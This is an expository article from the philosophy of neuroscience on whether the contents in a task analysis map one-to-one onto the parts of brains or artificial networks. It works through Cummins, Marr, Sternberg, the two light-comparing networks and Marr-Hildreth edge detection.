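# Content-isomorphic mechanistic explanation: matching represented contents one-to-one with the parts of neural systems

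## Task analyses, mechanisms and contents

A content-isomorphic mechanistic explanation explains something a brain or an artificial network can do, such as seeing the outline of a cup, by pairing the things the system has to represent one to one with its parts. It begins with a task analysis, which breaks the capacity into simpler steps and describes each step by its inputs and outputs. For example, one step might take in light intensities and output the positions of edges. The explanation also includes the claim that each item in the analysis has its own component, and that the components act on one another in the order given by the analysis.

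The idea draws on the philosophy of psychology and the philosophy of neuroscience. According to *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025), the received view in the former is that cognitive psychologists explain by functional analysis, and in the latter that neuroscientists explain by describing mechanisms. Both kinds of explanation seem to explain a whole by its parts, so it is easy to take a flow chart of mental steps for a rough wiring diagram of the brain. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a mistake.

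### Functional analysis

In *Functional analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins distinguished two ways of explaining why a thing behaves as it does. The first, which he calls the subsumption strategy, is to bring the behaviour under a general law. For example, some objects rise when released under water because they weigh less than the water they displace. This explanation applies Archimedes' principle, which holds for anything under water. The strategy belongs to an older view that all scientific explanation is deduction from laws, and that laws themselves follow from deeper laws, as the law of the simple pendulum follows from Newton's (an example from Cummins's later essay *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*).

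The other way is the analytical strategy, now called functional analysis. It analyses a complex capacity of a system into simpler capacities of the system or its components, which add up to the complex one when the system exercises them in an organised way. Cummins calls this organisation a "program", meaning anything that one could write as a flow chart. An assembly line, for example, can turn out a product because each worker or machine can do one job and they do those jobs in a certain order. On this account, a thing's function is whatever it contributes to such an analysis. The heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how blood carries food and oxygen around the body. It also makes a noise, but we do not call noise-making its function because no analysis of circulation appeals to it.

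Some analyses explain little. It is true that the circulatory system throbs at various speeds because the heart beats at various speeds, but this tells us almost nothing. Cummins holds that an analysis is more valuable the simpler the sub-capacities are than the capacity they explain, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more the explanation depends on how they are organised. This is why computers interested psychologists so much, as they offered a way to get from storing ones and zeros to solving logic problems. It is also why a person and a machine might solve a problem in substantially the same way although they are made of quite different materials.

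Two of Cummins's examples both satisfy the definition of an analysis, but they differ in whether the elements of the analysis match the parts of the system one-to-one. In a circuit diagram, each symbol stands for a physical object with a certain electrical capacity, so the symbols match the components. A recipe analyzes the capacity to bake a cake and explains how someone who knows nothing about cooking can do it. But the whole cook does the stirring, pouring and heating, so we don't expect each step to match a separate part of the cook.

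The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that if we explain one intelligent process by others, we then have to explain those, and so on without end. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, gives the usual reply that each round of analysis must yield simpler functions than the last, until they are simple enough for a physical device to perform and for a causal law to cover. Its example is colour vision. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz, building on Thomas Young, proposed that people see colours by combining the responses of three kinds of nerve fibre. He admitted that there was no anatomical evidence for them, but the theory predicted how colours mix and accounted for colour blindness. Physiologists identified the physical counterparts, the three types of cone cell in the retina, only in the twentieth century. The number of cone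 types matched the number of components in the theory, but the mixing experiments could not have guaranteed this. They established that three variables are enough to describe how people match colours, which is also compatible with cells that each respond to some blend of the three.

### Mechanisms, and Marr's three levels

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a set-up condition to a final one. Entities are things such as cells and molecules, and activities are what those things do. For example, when one neuron signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical charge. This depends on timing and on the cells being close enough for the molecules to get across. In a diagram such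 as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), give a similar definition in terms of component parts, the operations they perform, and their organisation. Their example is also the heart, with chambers that contract and relax and valves that stop blood from flowing backwards. They worry that describing mechanisms as having a start and a finish makes them sound linear, when real mechanisms constantly respond to the larger systems around them. They also observe that a component is often a mechanism too, so it can be explained in the same way one level down.

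A mechanistic explanation must identify the structures that produce a phenomenon, while a functional analysis can leave them out. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver concluded in 2011 that a functional analysis is an unfinished mechanistic explanation, a "sketch" that becomes complete when someone fills in the missing structures. *The Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models* (2020) disputes this. It argues that psychological and neural models are separate, starting from the fact that they come from different theoretical frameworks, use different basic terms and are tested by different experiments. If Piccinini and Craver are right, a box in a psychologist's flow chart is a placeholder for something that neuroscientists ought eventually to find, though not necessarily for exactly one thing.

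A third way of dividing up the work comes from the vision scientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) separated three levels at which to study anything that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns which system of representation it uses and the steps by which it gets from input to output, and the implementation level concerns how physical parts carry out those steps. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, repeat Marr's example of an adding machine, where the computational level covers the fact that it adds and the algorithmic level covers whether it uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals. Marr's levels are three kinds of question about one system, unlike levels of organisation, on which a whole sits above its parts.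 Many readers of Marr take the computational level to consist in stating the contents of the input and the output, for instance that the system gets from representations of shading to representations of shape. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr’s Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, accept that such statements pick out what needs explaining, but they think Marr also wanted a mathematical account of the task and of why the computation suits the world in which the system operates.

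### Content and vehicle

The printed word "red" can be black, and it has three letters. The colour it stands for isn't black and has no letters. Philosophers call the physical thing that represents the vehicle, and what it represents the content. One content can have many vehicles, as when "7", "VII" and the binary numeral "111" all stand for seven. One vehicle can also have different contents. Read as a decimal numeral, "111" stands for a hundred and eleven, and "red" means "net" in Spanish.

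How contents divide up does not settle how the vehicles that carry them divide up. In the phrase "unmarried man", one word conveys marital status and the other conveys sex. The word "bachelor" conveys both, but none of its letters or syllables conveys either one. To give a content-isomorphic explanation of a brain or network is to claim that it is like the phrase, with a separate part for each content. We cannot establish this from a task analysis alone, because the phrase and the single word convey the same information.

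### Isomorphism and homomorphism

The word "isomorphic" comes from mathematics, where it means having the same structure. Take three stations on a railway line, Ash, Birch and Cedar, in order of distance from the terminus, and three dots in a row on a map of the line, with the terminus at the left. On the stations there is the relation "no farther from the terminus than", and on the dots the relation "no farther to the right than". Match each station with its dot. No two stations share a dot, no dot is left over, and one station is no farther out than another exactly when its dot is no farther to the right. A matching like this is an isomorphism. In symbols, let R be a relation on a set A and S a relation on a set B. A function f that pairs the members of A with the members of B one to one, leaving none out, is an isomorphism if, for all x and y in A,

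x R y if and only if f(x) S f(y).

Now match the stations with fare zones instead. Ash and Birch are in zone 1 and Cedar is in zone 2, and the relation on the zones is "no higher in number than". The order survives, in that a station no farther out than another never has a higher zone number. But Ash and Birch have fallen together, and a passenger who knew only the zones could not say which of them is nearer the terminus. This is a homomorphism. It requires only that

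if x R y, then f(x) S f(y),

and it may send several things to one, or leave some members of B without a partner.

Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, stresses that it makes no sense to ask whether two things are isomorphic without specifying which relations the matching must preserve. The whole numbers can be paired one-to-one with the fractions, so the two sets are isomorphic if pairing is the only requirement. But no such pairing preserves order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, while there is no whole number between 2 and 3.

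A content-isomorphic explanation relates two sets. The first contains the contents in the task analysis, related roughly by "the system works out this one from that one". The second contains the components, related roughly by "the state of this one causally depends on the state of that one". An isomorphism between the sets rules out two contents sharing a component. A homomorphism from contents to components permits this, and a homomorphism from components to contents permits many cells to share one content. The exact conditions need more care than this.

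"Isomorphism" can also refer to a match between a neural system and the thing it represents, which is easy to confuse with the sense used here. For example, a network in the brainstem takes in signals about how fast the eye is moving and puts out signals about where the eye should be. It does this by integration, the mathematical operation that gets a distance from a velocity, and the eye's position is likewise the integral of its velocity. Bechtel and Shagrir call this match a morphism, though they add that in practice it is only ever partial and approximate. The content-isomorphic claim instead pairs a description of a task with the components of a brain. The brainstem network might mirror the eye perfectly and still have no separate component for each content in a psychologist's account of eye movements.

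### Neurons and artificial networks

A neuron sends signals mostly as brief electrical pulses called spikes. Spikes from a given cell are much alike, so physiologists count them, and the number per second is the cell's firing rate. The receptive field of a visual neuron is the region of the visual scene in which a stimulus changes the neuron's firing. Many cells in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, are sensitive to lines at a particular orientation. Such a cell might fire forty times a second when a vertical line falls in its receptive field and five times for a horizontal one. But it might fire twenty times a second for both a faint vertical line and a bold slanted one, so a physiologist could not distinguish the two from the rate alone.

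Firing rates are vehicles, and determining their contents requires more than measuring them. Rumana makes this point in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience* about retinal cells that respond to edges. To conclude from the recordings that these cells detect edges, one also needs a rule of interpretation, for example that a peak rate indicates an edge at a certain place and a lower rate indicates none.

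An artificial neural network consists of units, which are simple mathematical functions that only loosely resemble neurons. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and applies another function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output is called the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes its input from the one before. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network performs well, and engineers usually do not decide what any particular unit will represent.

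An activation vector lists the activations of all the units in a layer. If a layer had only two units, with activations 3 and 4, its vector would be (3, 4). A direction in the space of these vectors is a fixed way of combining the units. For example, the vector (3, 4) extends 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The same arithmetic applies to a layer with a thousand units, whose space has a thousand dimensions. The vector (5, 2.5) also gives 5 along (0.6, 0.8), though both units have changed. If a later layer receives only this combination, it will respond the same way to both states, so the direction is a better candidate for a vehicle than either unit. A single unit is the special case in which the direction is (1, 0) or (0, 1). The firing rates of many neurons recorded together also form a vector. A "part" may therefore be a cell, a population of cells, a unit or a direction,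 and a one-to-one match that fails for cells might still hold for directions.

### One part for each content?

A well-known memory experiment from the 1960s illustrates all of this. The psychologist Saul Sternberg gave people a list of numbers, waited, then presented a test number and had them pull one of two levers to indicate whether it had been on the list. In the 2025 paper, Rumana describes five successive steps in which participants encode the marks on the paper, represent the numbers, identify whether the test number was among them, reach a verdict and respond. Each step has a counterpart in the task itself, where ink marks make up digits, the digits denote numbers, and so on up to the fact that makes one lever correct.

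Sternberg found that people took as long to answer when the number had been on the list as when it hadn't. If they had stopped searching once they found a match, they should have answered faster when the number was there. Sternberg inferred that they compared the test number with every item before answering. So with a list of six numbers, the single step "was it on the list?" becomes six comparisons. Rumana concludes that there is a homomorphism from the task to the mechanism but no isomorphism, because the mechanism has finer steps than the task. Rumana points out that a homomorphism is also easy to find, since any chain of five steps maps onto any other chain of five. Rumana therefore also requires each step in the mechanism to register the task step it corresponds to, and concedes that psychologists generally leave this registering unexplained.

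Sternberg's response times are evidence about the order of the steps, but they don't show whether six groups of cells make the six comparisons or one group makes them in turn. Helmholtz's three fibres turned out to be three types of cell, but a single cook carries out all the steps of a recipe. These cases raise the question of whether a brain or network must contain one part for each content that a psychologist writes into the boxes of a diagram.

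## What a one-to-one mapping requires

Before asking whether a brain or network has one part for each content, we need to say what a match would be. Draw the task analysis as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a content, such as "there is an edge here", and an arrow runs from one content to another if the system is supposed to work out the latter from the former. Then draw the mechanism as another graph, whose points are components and whose arrows are causal relations. A content-isomorphic explanation claims that there is a function f from contents to components that meets four conditions:

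1. *Coverage.* Every content c in the analysis has a component f(c).
2. *Separateness.* No component serves two contents. If c and d are different contents, then f(c) and f(d) are different components.
3. *Carrying.* The component f(c) represents c, the content paired with it.
4. *Causal match.* The analysis has an arrow from c to d if and only if some intervention on f(c) changes f(d) while the other paired components stay fixed.

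The last clause is there because one component can affect another indirectly. Suppose a system uses an object's edges to work out its size, and its size to work out its distance. Changing the component for edges will also change the component for distance, but only through the component for size. If we didn't hold that component fixed, we would have to draw an arrow from edges to distance that the analysis doesn't contain.

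The conditions allow the mechanism to have parts that pair with nothing in the task analysis, such as blood vessels and cells that only relay a signal. Strictly, then, the task analysis is isomorphic to a subset of the mechanism's parts.

Carrying is harder to define than the rest. Pohl, Barack and colleagues (2026) separate several things that neuroscientists may mean when they say that a neural response represents a feature. They may mean that the response is sensitive to the feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, or functional, which means that the brain uses it downstream. A cell that fires faster when a light is brighter is sensitive to brightness. If it also fires faster when the light is bigger, it isn't invariant to size, and its rate alone won't distinguish a small bright light from a large dim one. If it affects no other cell, the brain doesn't use its response, though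 a physiologist may still be able to use it to learn about brightness. The one-to-one claim is easy to satisfy if carrying a content requires only sensitivity, and much harder if it requires all four properties.

### Dropping a condition

If any one of the conditions fails, only a weaker claim remains. Without coverage, the mapping is partial. One example involves SUSTAIN, a computer model of how people learn to sort things into categories. Its developers proposed that the hippocampus builds new clusters of remembered examples, the perirhinal cortex detects familiarity, and the prefrontal cortex directs storage and retrieval. Weiskopf points out in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that this proposal leaves out the store of examples itself, probably because it is spread over wide regions of cortex.

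Without separateness, every content still has a vehicle, but several contents may share the same one. For example, the word "bachelor" represents both being unmarried and being a man.

If the parts don't have to carry the contents, the claim is only that the wiring has the same shape as the flow chart. This is close to a well-known account of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers requires that the system divide into suitable parts whose causal relations are isomorphic to the transitions in the computation. This requirement doesn't involve contents, so a network that compares two lights and one that compares the weights of two parcels could implement the same computation.

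Without the causal match, the mapping only lists which component carries which content. It does not explain how the system gets from one content to another, and some of the components might play no causal role. Researchers can check for such components in artificial networks by copying a component's state from one run of the network into another and observing what changes.

### Two lights

Suppose a system has to judge which of two lights is brighter. The left light has an intensity of 7 and the right light has an intensity of 4. The task analysis has three contents (the left intensity, the right intensity and the verdict), with an arrow from each intensity to the verdict.

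The intensity network can do this. It has one unit for each light, with an activation of 7 for the left light and 4 for the right. An output unit subtracts the right activation from the left and produces "left" if the result is positive. Changing the left unit from 7 to 2 switches the output to "right", and so does changing the right unit from 4 to 9. Neither intensity unit affects the other. This network meets all four conditions.

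Another network, the sum-and-difference network, also has two units before its output, but one adds the intensities and the other subtracts them. Their activations are 11 and 3, and the output unit answers "left" if the difference is positive. The two networks give the same answer for every pair of lights. But in the sum-and-difference network no unit carries either intensity. A difference of 3 might come from 7 and 4 or from 103 and 100, and a sum of 11 might come from 7 and 4 or from 1 and 10. The intensities are still recoverable from the two units together:

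left = ½ × 11 + ½ × 3 = 7

right = ½ × 11 − ½ × 3 = 4

A statistical model fitted to the activity of both units would therefore decode each intensity perfectly. Successful decoding doesn't show that a system has a separate unit for each thing the researcher decodes.

The sum-and-difference network fails if only units count as components, but passes if directions in its activity space also count. Half the sum plus half the difference is a direction corresponding to the left intensity, and half the sum minus half the difference is a direction corresponding to the right. We can also intervene on one without changing the other. To change the left intensity from 7 to 2 and leave the right at 4, we set the sum unit to 6 and the difference unit to −2. The answer switches to "right", as it does in the intensity network.

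The intensity network has directions for the sum and the difference too, so under this generous rule it also matches an analysis in which the system computes the sum and the difference and bases its verdict on the difference. Each network now matches both analyses, so a one-to-one match no longer distinguishes them.

If we instead count only directions that later stages read, neither network has a component for either intensity, so even the intensity network fails the one-to-one requirement. The output of both networks depends only on the difference between the intensities. If both lights get brighter by 3, to 10 and 7, the difference is still 3 and the output doesn't change.

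The three rules give three different results for the same wiring and behaviour. Weiskopf's later paper *The Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models* holds that modellers choose on pragmatic grounds which of a system's components to represent, and in how much detail. If the choice of what to count as a component is also pragmatic, there is no further fact about whether the sum-and-difference network "really" has a part for each intensity. Someone who thinks there is such a fact has to defend one of the rules, preferably before seeing what results it gives for particular networks.

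### Algorithmic homuncularism

Philosophers have made several claims similar to the one-to-one claim. The closest is "algorithmic homuncularism", which Burnston describes and rejects in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*. Philosophers use "homunculus", or "little man", for a part of the mind that does some of the whole mind's work. Algorithmic homuncularism consists of two claims. The first, injective mapping, is that each content in an algorithm has its own physical part, which amounts to coverage, separateness and carrying combined. The second, causal isomorphism, is that each step of the algorithm corresponds to a particular causal relation between those parts.

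Burnston illustrates the mapping with Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and Katherine Conen's model of how monkeys choose between rewards. Economists tend to think of choice as assigning a value to each option and then comparing the values. In the model, some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, represent the options and their values, and feed other cells that represent the value of the chosen option. Each stage in the economists' account corresponds to a population of cells.

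Burnston's version is stricter than the four conditions in one respect, because it requires the parts to be distinct in space and time. In the sum-and-difference network, the directions for the two intensities use the same two units at the same moment. So if directions count as components, the network can satisfy the four conditions without being an example of algorithmic homuncularism.

Burnston regards Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* as the clearest statement of the view. Shea starts from task functions, outcomes that a system reliably produces because natural selection, learning or a designer shaped it to. A system has representations when it implements an algorithm for performing such a function. The system must be able to exploit some relation between its internal vehicles and the environment, such as a correlation, and must process those vehicles in a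 way that suits the relation. Shea adds that an algorithm usually needs different contents at different stages to explain anything.

Shea is motivated partly by the fact that countless internal processes could produce the same behaviour, as the two light-comparing networks do. If organisms really have representations, there must be a fact about which process is going on inside them, and Shea looks for it in the contents of individual parts and the causal relations between them. Burnston thinks realism requires less. In Burnston's view, two contents have distinct vehicles if variation in each makes its own difference to how the system's activity unfolds, and those differences help the system do its task. The vehicles may use exactly the same cells. An even weaker condition, which Burnston calls algorithmic coherence, requires only that elements of the activity correlate with the contents in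 an algorithm. Burnston bases the case against homuncularism on cells in the prefrontal cortex that respond to several task variables at once.

Shea may not be committed to strict separateness. When discussing an experiment in which monkeys judge either the motion or the colour of some dots, Shea posits a single input vehicle with two dimensions of variation, one for motion and one for colour. That is one component with two contents, unless each dimension counts as a component.

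### The mirror constraint

The philosopher of language Gareth Evans discussed a similar problem in 1981. He considered a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form a hundred sentences. One theory of the language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has an axiom for each name and each predicate, and derives the meanings of the sentences from those. The theories agree about every sentence, so we can't tell which one a speaker tacitly knows by asking what the sentences mean.

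Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows the word-by-word theory if the speaker has a separate disposition for each word, and that learning and damage could provide evidence of this. Someone who lost the disposition for one name would stop understanding ten sentences at once. If there were a disposition for each sentence instead, the speaker could lose just one. Martin Davies later gave the name "mirror constraint" to the general requirement that the causal structure of the speaker's ability mirror the structure of derivations in the theory. Where the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of two sentences, a single state must help explain why the speaker understands both.

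The two networks that compare lights also differ in how damage affects them. If the left unit of the intensity network is stuck at zero, the network always outputs "right". The same damage to the other network's sum unit has no effect on the output, which does not depend on that unit.

The mirror constraint thus has counterparts to coverage, separateness and the causal match, but they apply to axioms instead of contents. Its carrying requirement is weaker. Evans denied that the states of tacit knowledge are beliefs, and a state could be the common cause of someone's understanding ten sentences without being a symbol that later processes read. The state also does not have to be in one place.

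### Mapping models onto mechanisms

Other related claims concern what it takes to explain something. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism responsible. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's components, activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations.

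One of their test cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, which concerns people wagging their two index fingers in time with a metronome. The fingers can move in phase (both towards the midline, then both away) or out of phase (both left, then both right). When the metronome speeds up past a certain rate, people who began out of phase switch to moving in phase without meaning to. The model has a single equation for φ, the lag between the fingers:

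dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The fingers move in phase when φ = 0 and out of phase when φ = π, or half a cycle. Near φ = π, a small disturbance grows at the rate a − 4b, so it dies away only if b/a is more than a quarter. This ratio falls as the fingers speed up, and once it drops below a quarter, only in-phase movement is stable.

The equation fits the behaviour well, but no term in it stands for a neuron or a muscle, so mechanists conclude that it describes the switch without explaining it. Povich reports the opposing case in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*. The model makes accurate predictions and also fits the limbs of two people moving together, which suggests that it captures something general. Kaplan and Craver also hold that models explain more as they include more relevant detail. Ross observes in *Dynamical Models and Explanation* that their position has met significant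 resistance in this area from people who think mathematical models can explain without referring to mechanisms.

Kaplan and Craver's requirement is weaker than a one-to-one match of contents, because it does not refer to contents and it allows a variable to correspond to a property of the whole system. It is also a different kind of thesis, a standard for models. If nothing in a brain matched a certain psychological model, the model would fail to explain, but this would not be a counterexample to the requirement.

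### Are psychological models mechanism sketches?

Piccinini and Craver's thesis that functional analyses are mechanism sketches applies the same outlook to psychology. In a post about the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini calls such analyses "elliptical" mechanistic explanations. The main argument is that functions and structures constrain one another. De Vivo (2016), in *Reconciling New Mechanism and Psychological Explanation*, quotes their definition, which says that a functional analysis directly constrains a mechanistic explanation if the functions it describes restrict the range of structures that could perform them. A mechanistic explanation directly constrains a functional analysis if the structures restrict the functions. For example, some psychological theories have one box for beliefs and another for desires. Whatever implements those boxes must distinguish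 the two kinds of representation and process them differently, which not every structure can do.

The sketch thesis doesn't imply that there is one part for each box. Povich, who defends it, expects the parts that play the roles of belief and desire to be widely distributed and to each have several functions. He is willing to count any robustly detectable set of structural properties as a component. The thesis could be true of a brain in which no two contents had separate components.

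*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver support a premise about what functional analyses are with reasons that concern only what they should be like. Even if psychologists ought to care about which structures perform the functions in their models, their existing models wouldn't necessarily be incomplete descriptions of those structures.

Weiskopf objects that many good psychological models have parts that don't correspond straightforwardly to anything in the brain. Sometimes modellers treat a collection of things as a single thing. A model of how people understand sentences includes a limited quantity called "activation", which corresponds to neurotransmitter function, metabolic support and the condition of the brain's connections together. Modellers also divide systems by function in ways that cut across their physical divisions. Several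 models of categorisation have "attentional gates", points at which attention affects how much each feature matters, but this need not happen at a particular place in the brain. And sometimes modellers make things up. In JIM, a model of object recognition, units fire in synchrony because of special links that transmit signals at infinite speed, which its developers knew was false.

These cases break the one-to-one match in different ways. Activation has many counterparts, and a gate's counterpart may be mixed up with those of other functions. The infinitely fast links have no counterpart, although brain regions sometimes synchronise by other means. Weiskopf argues that the models are still explanatory, because we can use them to answer questions about what would happen under different conditions and to find possible ways of changing the outcome.

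Craver has proposed that a real part of a mechanism should have a stable cluster of properties, be detectable by several independent methods, be open to manipulation, and exist in normal conditions. Weiskopf argues that attentional gates pass these tests. Experimenters can strengthen attention with rewards and disrupt it with distractors, and its effects appear in judgements of similarity as well as in categorisation. Weiskopf concludes that the tests are not specific to mechanisms. One could equally conclude that attentional gates are spread-out components of a mechanism, and Povich's permissive notion of a component supports this reading. Weiskopf replies that if components can be spread across the brain, it becomes hard to say where a mechanism ends. The mechanism for SUSTAIN, for example, might include much of the neocortex. This disagreement is much like the one over whether to count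 directions in the sum-and-difference network.

In 2017 Weiskopf also argued that if a sketch lacks details about how each part works, completing it requires explaining how the parts of those parts work, and so on down. If the missing details are at the same level as the sketch, psychologists can supply them in their own terms. Povich answers that we move down a level only when we explain how something performs a function, not when we identify what performs it. This seems right, and it means that a psychologist can ask which component carries a content without having to give endless further explanations, though it doesn't show that there will be one such component.

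### What is a task?

According to Rumana, Lawrence Shapiro objects to the sketch thesis on the grounds that some explanations are complete without mentioning parts. For example, Sternberg found that people took no longer to answer when the test number was missing from the list than when it was there. The explanation is that they compared the number with every item either way, and naming the cells involved wouldn't improve that explanation.

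Rumana accepts this for explanations of why one thing happened rather than another and of general types of behaviour. But Rumana argues that the sketch thesis still holds for explanations of everything about one particular response, such as a participant pulling a lever on a certain trial, because anything that made a difference to that event is then relevant, including the cells.

But even this restricted thesis depends on what a task is. On one view, a task is what a mechanism does, or what natural selection shaped it to do. Then a functional analysis describes nothing beyond the mechanism, and Piccinini and Craver are right. On the other view, a task exists independently of whatever performs it. In Sternberg's experiment, the facts that make one lever correct, from the ink marks to the meaning the instructions give each lever, are not parts of the participant's brain. To explain how participants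 answer correctly, we have to describe how the task's structure corresponds to the mechanism's, and a description of the mechanism alone doesn't do that. Rumana favours the second view, but expects many philosophers to dislike the abstract objects it involves, and argues only that the sketch thesis is false if this view is true.

The same choice arises for the one-to-one claim. If we define the task as whatever the mechanism does, we can always revise the analysis to fit the mechanism. For example, the sum-and-difference network's task would be to find a difference and check its sign, and the network would match the analysis by construction. The claim can be wrong only if something other than the mechanism determines the contents in the analysis, such as the demands of the situation or evidence from response times.

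Rumana's own mapping from task to mechanism is looser than the four conditions require. Steps in the mechanism need only register elements of the task, which they do by satisfying constraints that those elements place on the whole mechanism. Registering differs from carrying a content because it cannot be wrong, whereas a cell that represents an edge misrepresents if it fires when there is no edge.

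### Similarity between patterns

Neuroscientists often compare a brain with a model without pairing up their parts. The idea behind this goes back to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who proposed in 1970 that an internal state needn't resemble the thing it represents, as long as the relations among internal states match the relations among the things. They called this second-order isomorphism. For example, the state for orange doesn't have to be orange, but it should be more like the state for red than like the state for blue. *Second order isomorphism* criticizes the usual view that the theory is about static representations, and suggests instead that the representations play an active role, so that a collection of them can work out analogies.

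Representational similarity analysis is a method based on this idea. Researchers record the pattern of activity for each stimulus in a set and tabulate the distance between each pair of patterns. They make a similar table for a model or another brain and see how well the tables agree. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) hold in *Representational geometry* that these distances capture both the information in a population of neurons and the format in which the population represents it.

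The networks that compare lights show how much such a table can leave out. For three pairs of lights with intensities 7 and 4, 4 and 7, and 5 and 5, the states of the intensity network are (7, 4), (4, 7) and (5, 5). The first two are about 4.2 apart, and each is about 2.2 from the third. In the sum-and-difference network the states are (11, 3), (11, −3) and (10, 0). The first two are 6 apart, and each is about 3.2 from the third. Every distance is larger by a factor of the square root of 2, as it would be for any set of lights. The tables therefore agree apart from scale, yet only the intensity network has a unit for each intensity. If "format" includes which unit carries what, the distances don't capture it. They also don't depend on what the output unit does, so they provide no evidence of a causal match.

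Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakes of this kind may account for contradictory findings about whether artificial networks see as primates do. Researchers infer from two systems' similar tables that the systems work by similar mechanisms, which doesn't follow. *Representation biases* (2025) raises a further problem. Comparing tables, like clustering and similar methods, assumes that the features that account for most of the variation in activity are the most important. The paper tests this assumption by comparing simple features, such as whether a shape is a circle, with features that depend on a combination, such as whether a shape is either yellow or checkered but not both. The assumption can fail badly even in the sum-and-difference network. If the two lights brighten and dim together over a day, most of the variation will be in the sum unit, which has no effect on the answer.

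## Edges, sound location and opponent colours: three attempts at the mapping

In the networks that compare lights, we know what each unit does because we specified it. For an animal, researchers have to work out both the contents and the components from evidence. David Marr and Ellen Hildreth found a mathematical solution to the problem of seeing edges, then suggested which cells might carry it out. Physiologists studying how barn owls locate sounds traced a path through the owl's brain from its ears to its neck. Psychologists inferred the contents of colour vision from people's reports, and physiologists then looked for cells to match.

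### Finding edges

The task is to find the positions of physical edges, such as the rim of a cup, from the light intensities in the retinal image. Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, begin with the problem that intensity changes occur over very different distances. The shading on a cup varies gradually across its whole width, while a scratch in the glaze may be thinner than a hair. No single filter suits both, so they propose blurring the image by several amounts and looking for intensity changes in each copy.

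Blurring replaces the intensity at each point with a weighted average of the intensities around it. Marr and Hildreth want the blur to remove variation that is finer than a certain scale. They also want it to draw only on nearby points, because the things that cause changes in intensity (creases, shadows, marks, the boundaries of objects) are each in a particular place. These requirements conflict, and the best compromise is the bell-shaped Gaussian function. In one dimension it is

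G(x) = [1 / (σ√(2π))] exp(−x² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the width of the blur.

An edge is then a place where the slope of the blurred intensity reaches a peak. The second derivative measures how the slope is changing, so it is positive just before the peak and negative just after it. Marr and Hildreth call the point where this derivative passes through zero a zero-crossing.

Suppose the intensity along a row of eight points jumps from 2 to 8, and the row continues unchanged beyond both ends. We blur the row by replacing each point's value with half of that value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. We then approximate the second derivative at each point by adding its two neighbours' blurred values and subtracting twice its own blurred value.

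| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Blurred | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second difference | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

At point 4, for example, the second difference is 2 + 6.5 − 2 × 3.5 = 1.5. The sign changes between points 4 and 5, where the original intensity jumps.

In a two-dimensional image, the second derivative depends on the direction in which we measure it. Measuring it in many directions would take a lot of computation. Marr and Hildreth therefore use the Laplacian, written ∇², which adds the second derivatives in two perpendicular directions and gives the same result however we turn the axes. It finds edges in the right place as long as intensity varies roughly linearly along them, and otherwise it can put them slightly to one side. Their proposal is that early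 vision finds the zero-crossings of

∇²G * I,

where I is the image and * stands for convolution, the operation of taking the same weighted sum around every point.

Blurring an image and then taking its second derivative gives the same result as applying a single combined filter, which is why the formula contains only one filter, ∇²G. In the example, the combined filter has the weights ¼, 0, −½, 0, ¼. At point 4 it gives ¼ × 2 − ½ × 2 + ¼ × 8 = 1.5, as before. So even if a task analysis has one box for the blurred image and another for its second derivative, a brain could find the same edges without any component for the blurred image.

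### Which cells find the edges?

The combined filter has a central region with one sign and a surround with the other. Many cells on the way from the eye to the cortex have receptive fields like this. On-centre cells fire most when light falls on the middle of the field and the surround is dark, and off-centre cells do the reverse. Marr and Hildreth suggest that such cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to the cortex, carry the values of ∇²G * I. A firing rate can't be negative, so one type of cell carries the positive values and the other the negative ones. This already pairs one quantity with two populations, unless we count them as one component.

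If an on-centre cell and a neighbouring off-centre cell are both active, the filter's output must change sign somewhere between them. A cell that fires only when it receives signals from both would therefore detect a zero-crossing. A cell connected to several such pairs in a row would detect a short line of zero-crossings at a particular orientation. Marr and Hildreth propose that some of the "simple cells" in the primary visual cortex work like this, and that their firing rates also indicate how strong the change in intensity is.

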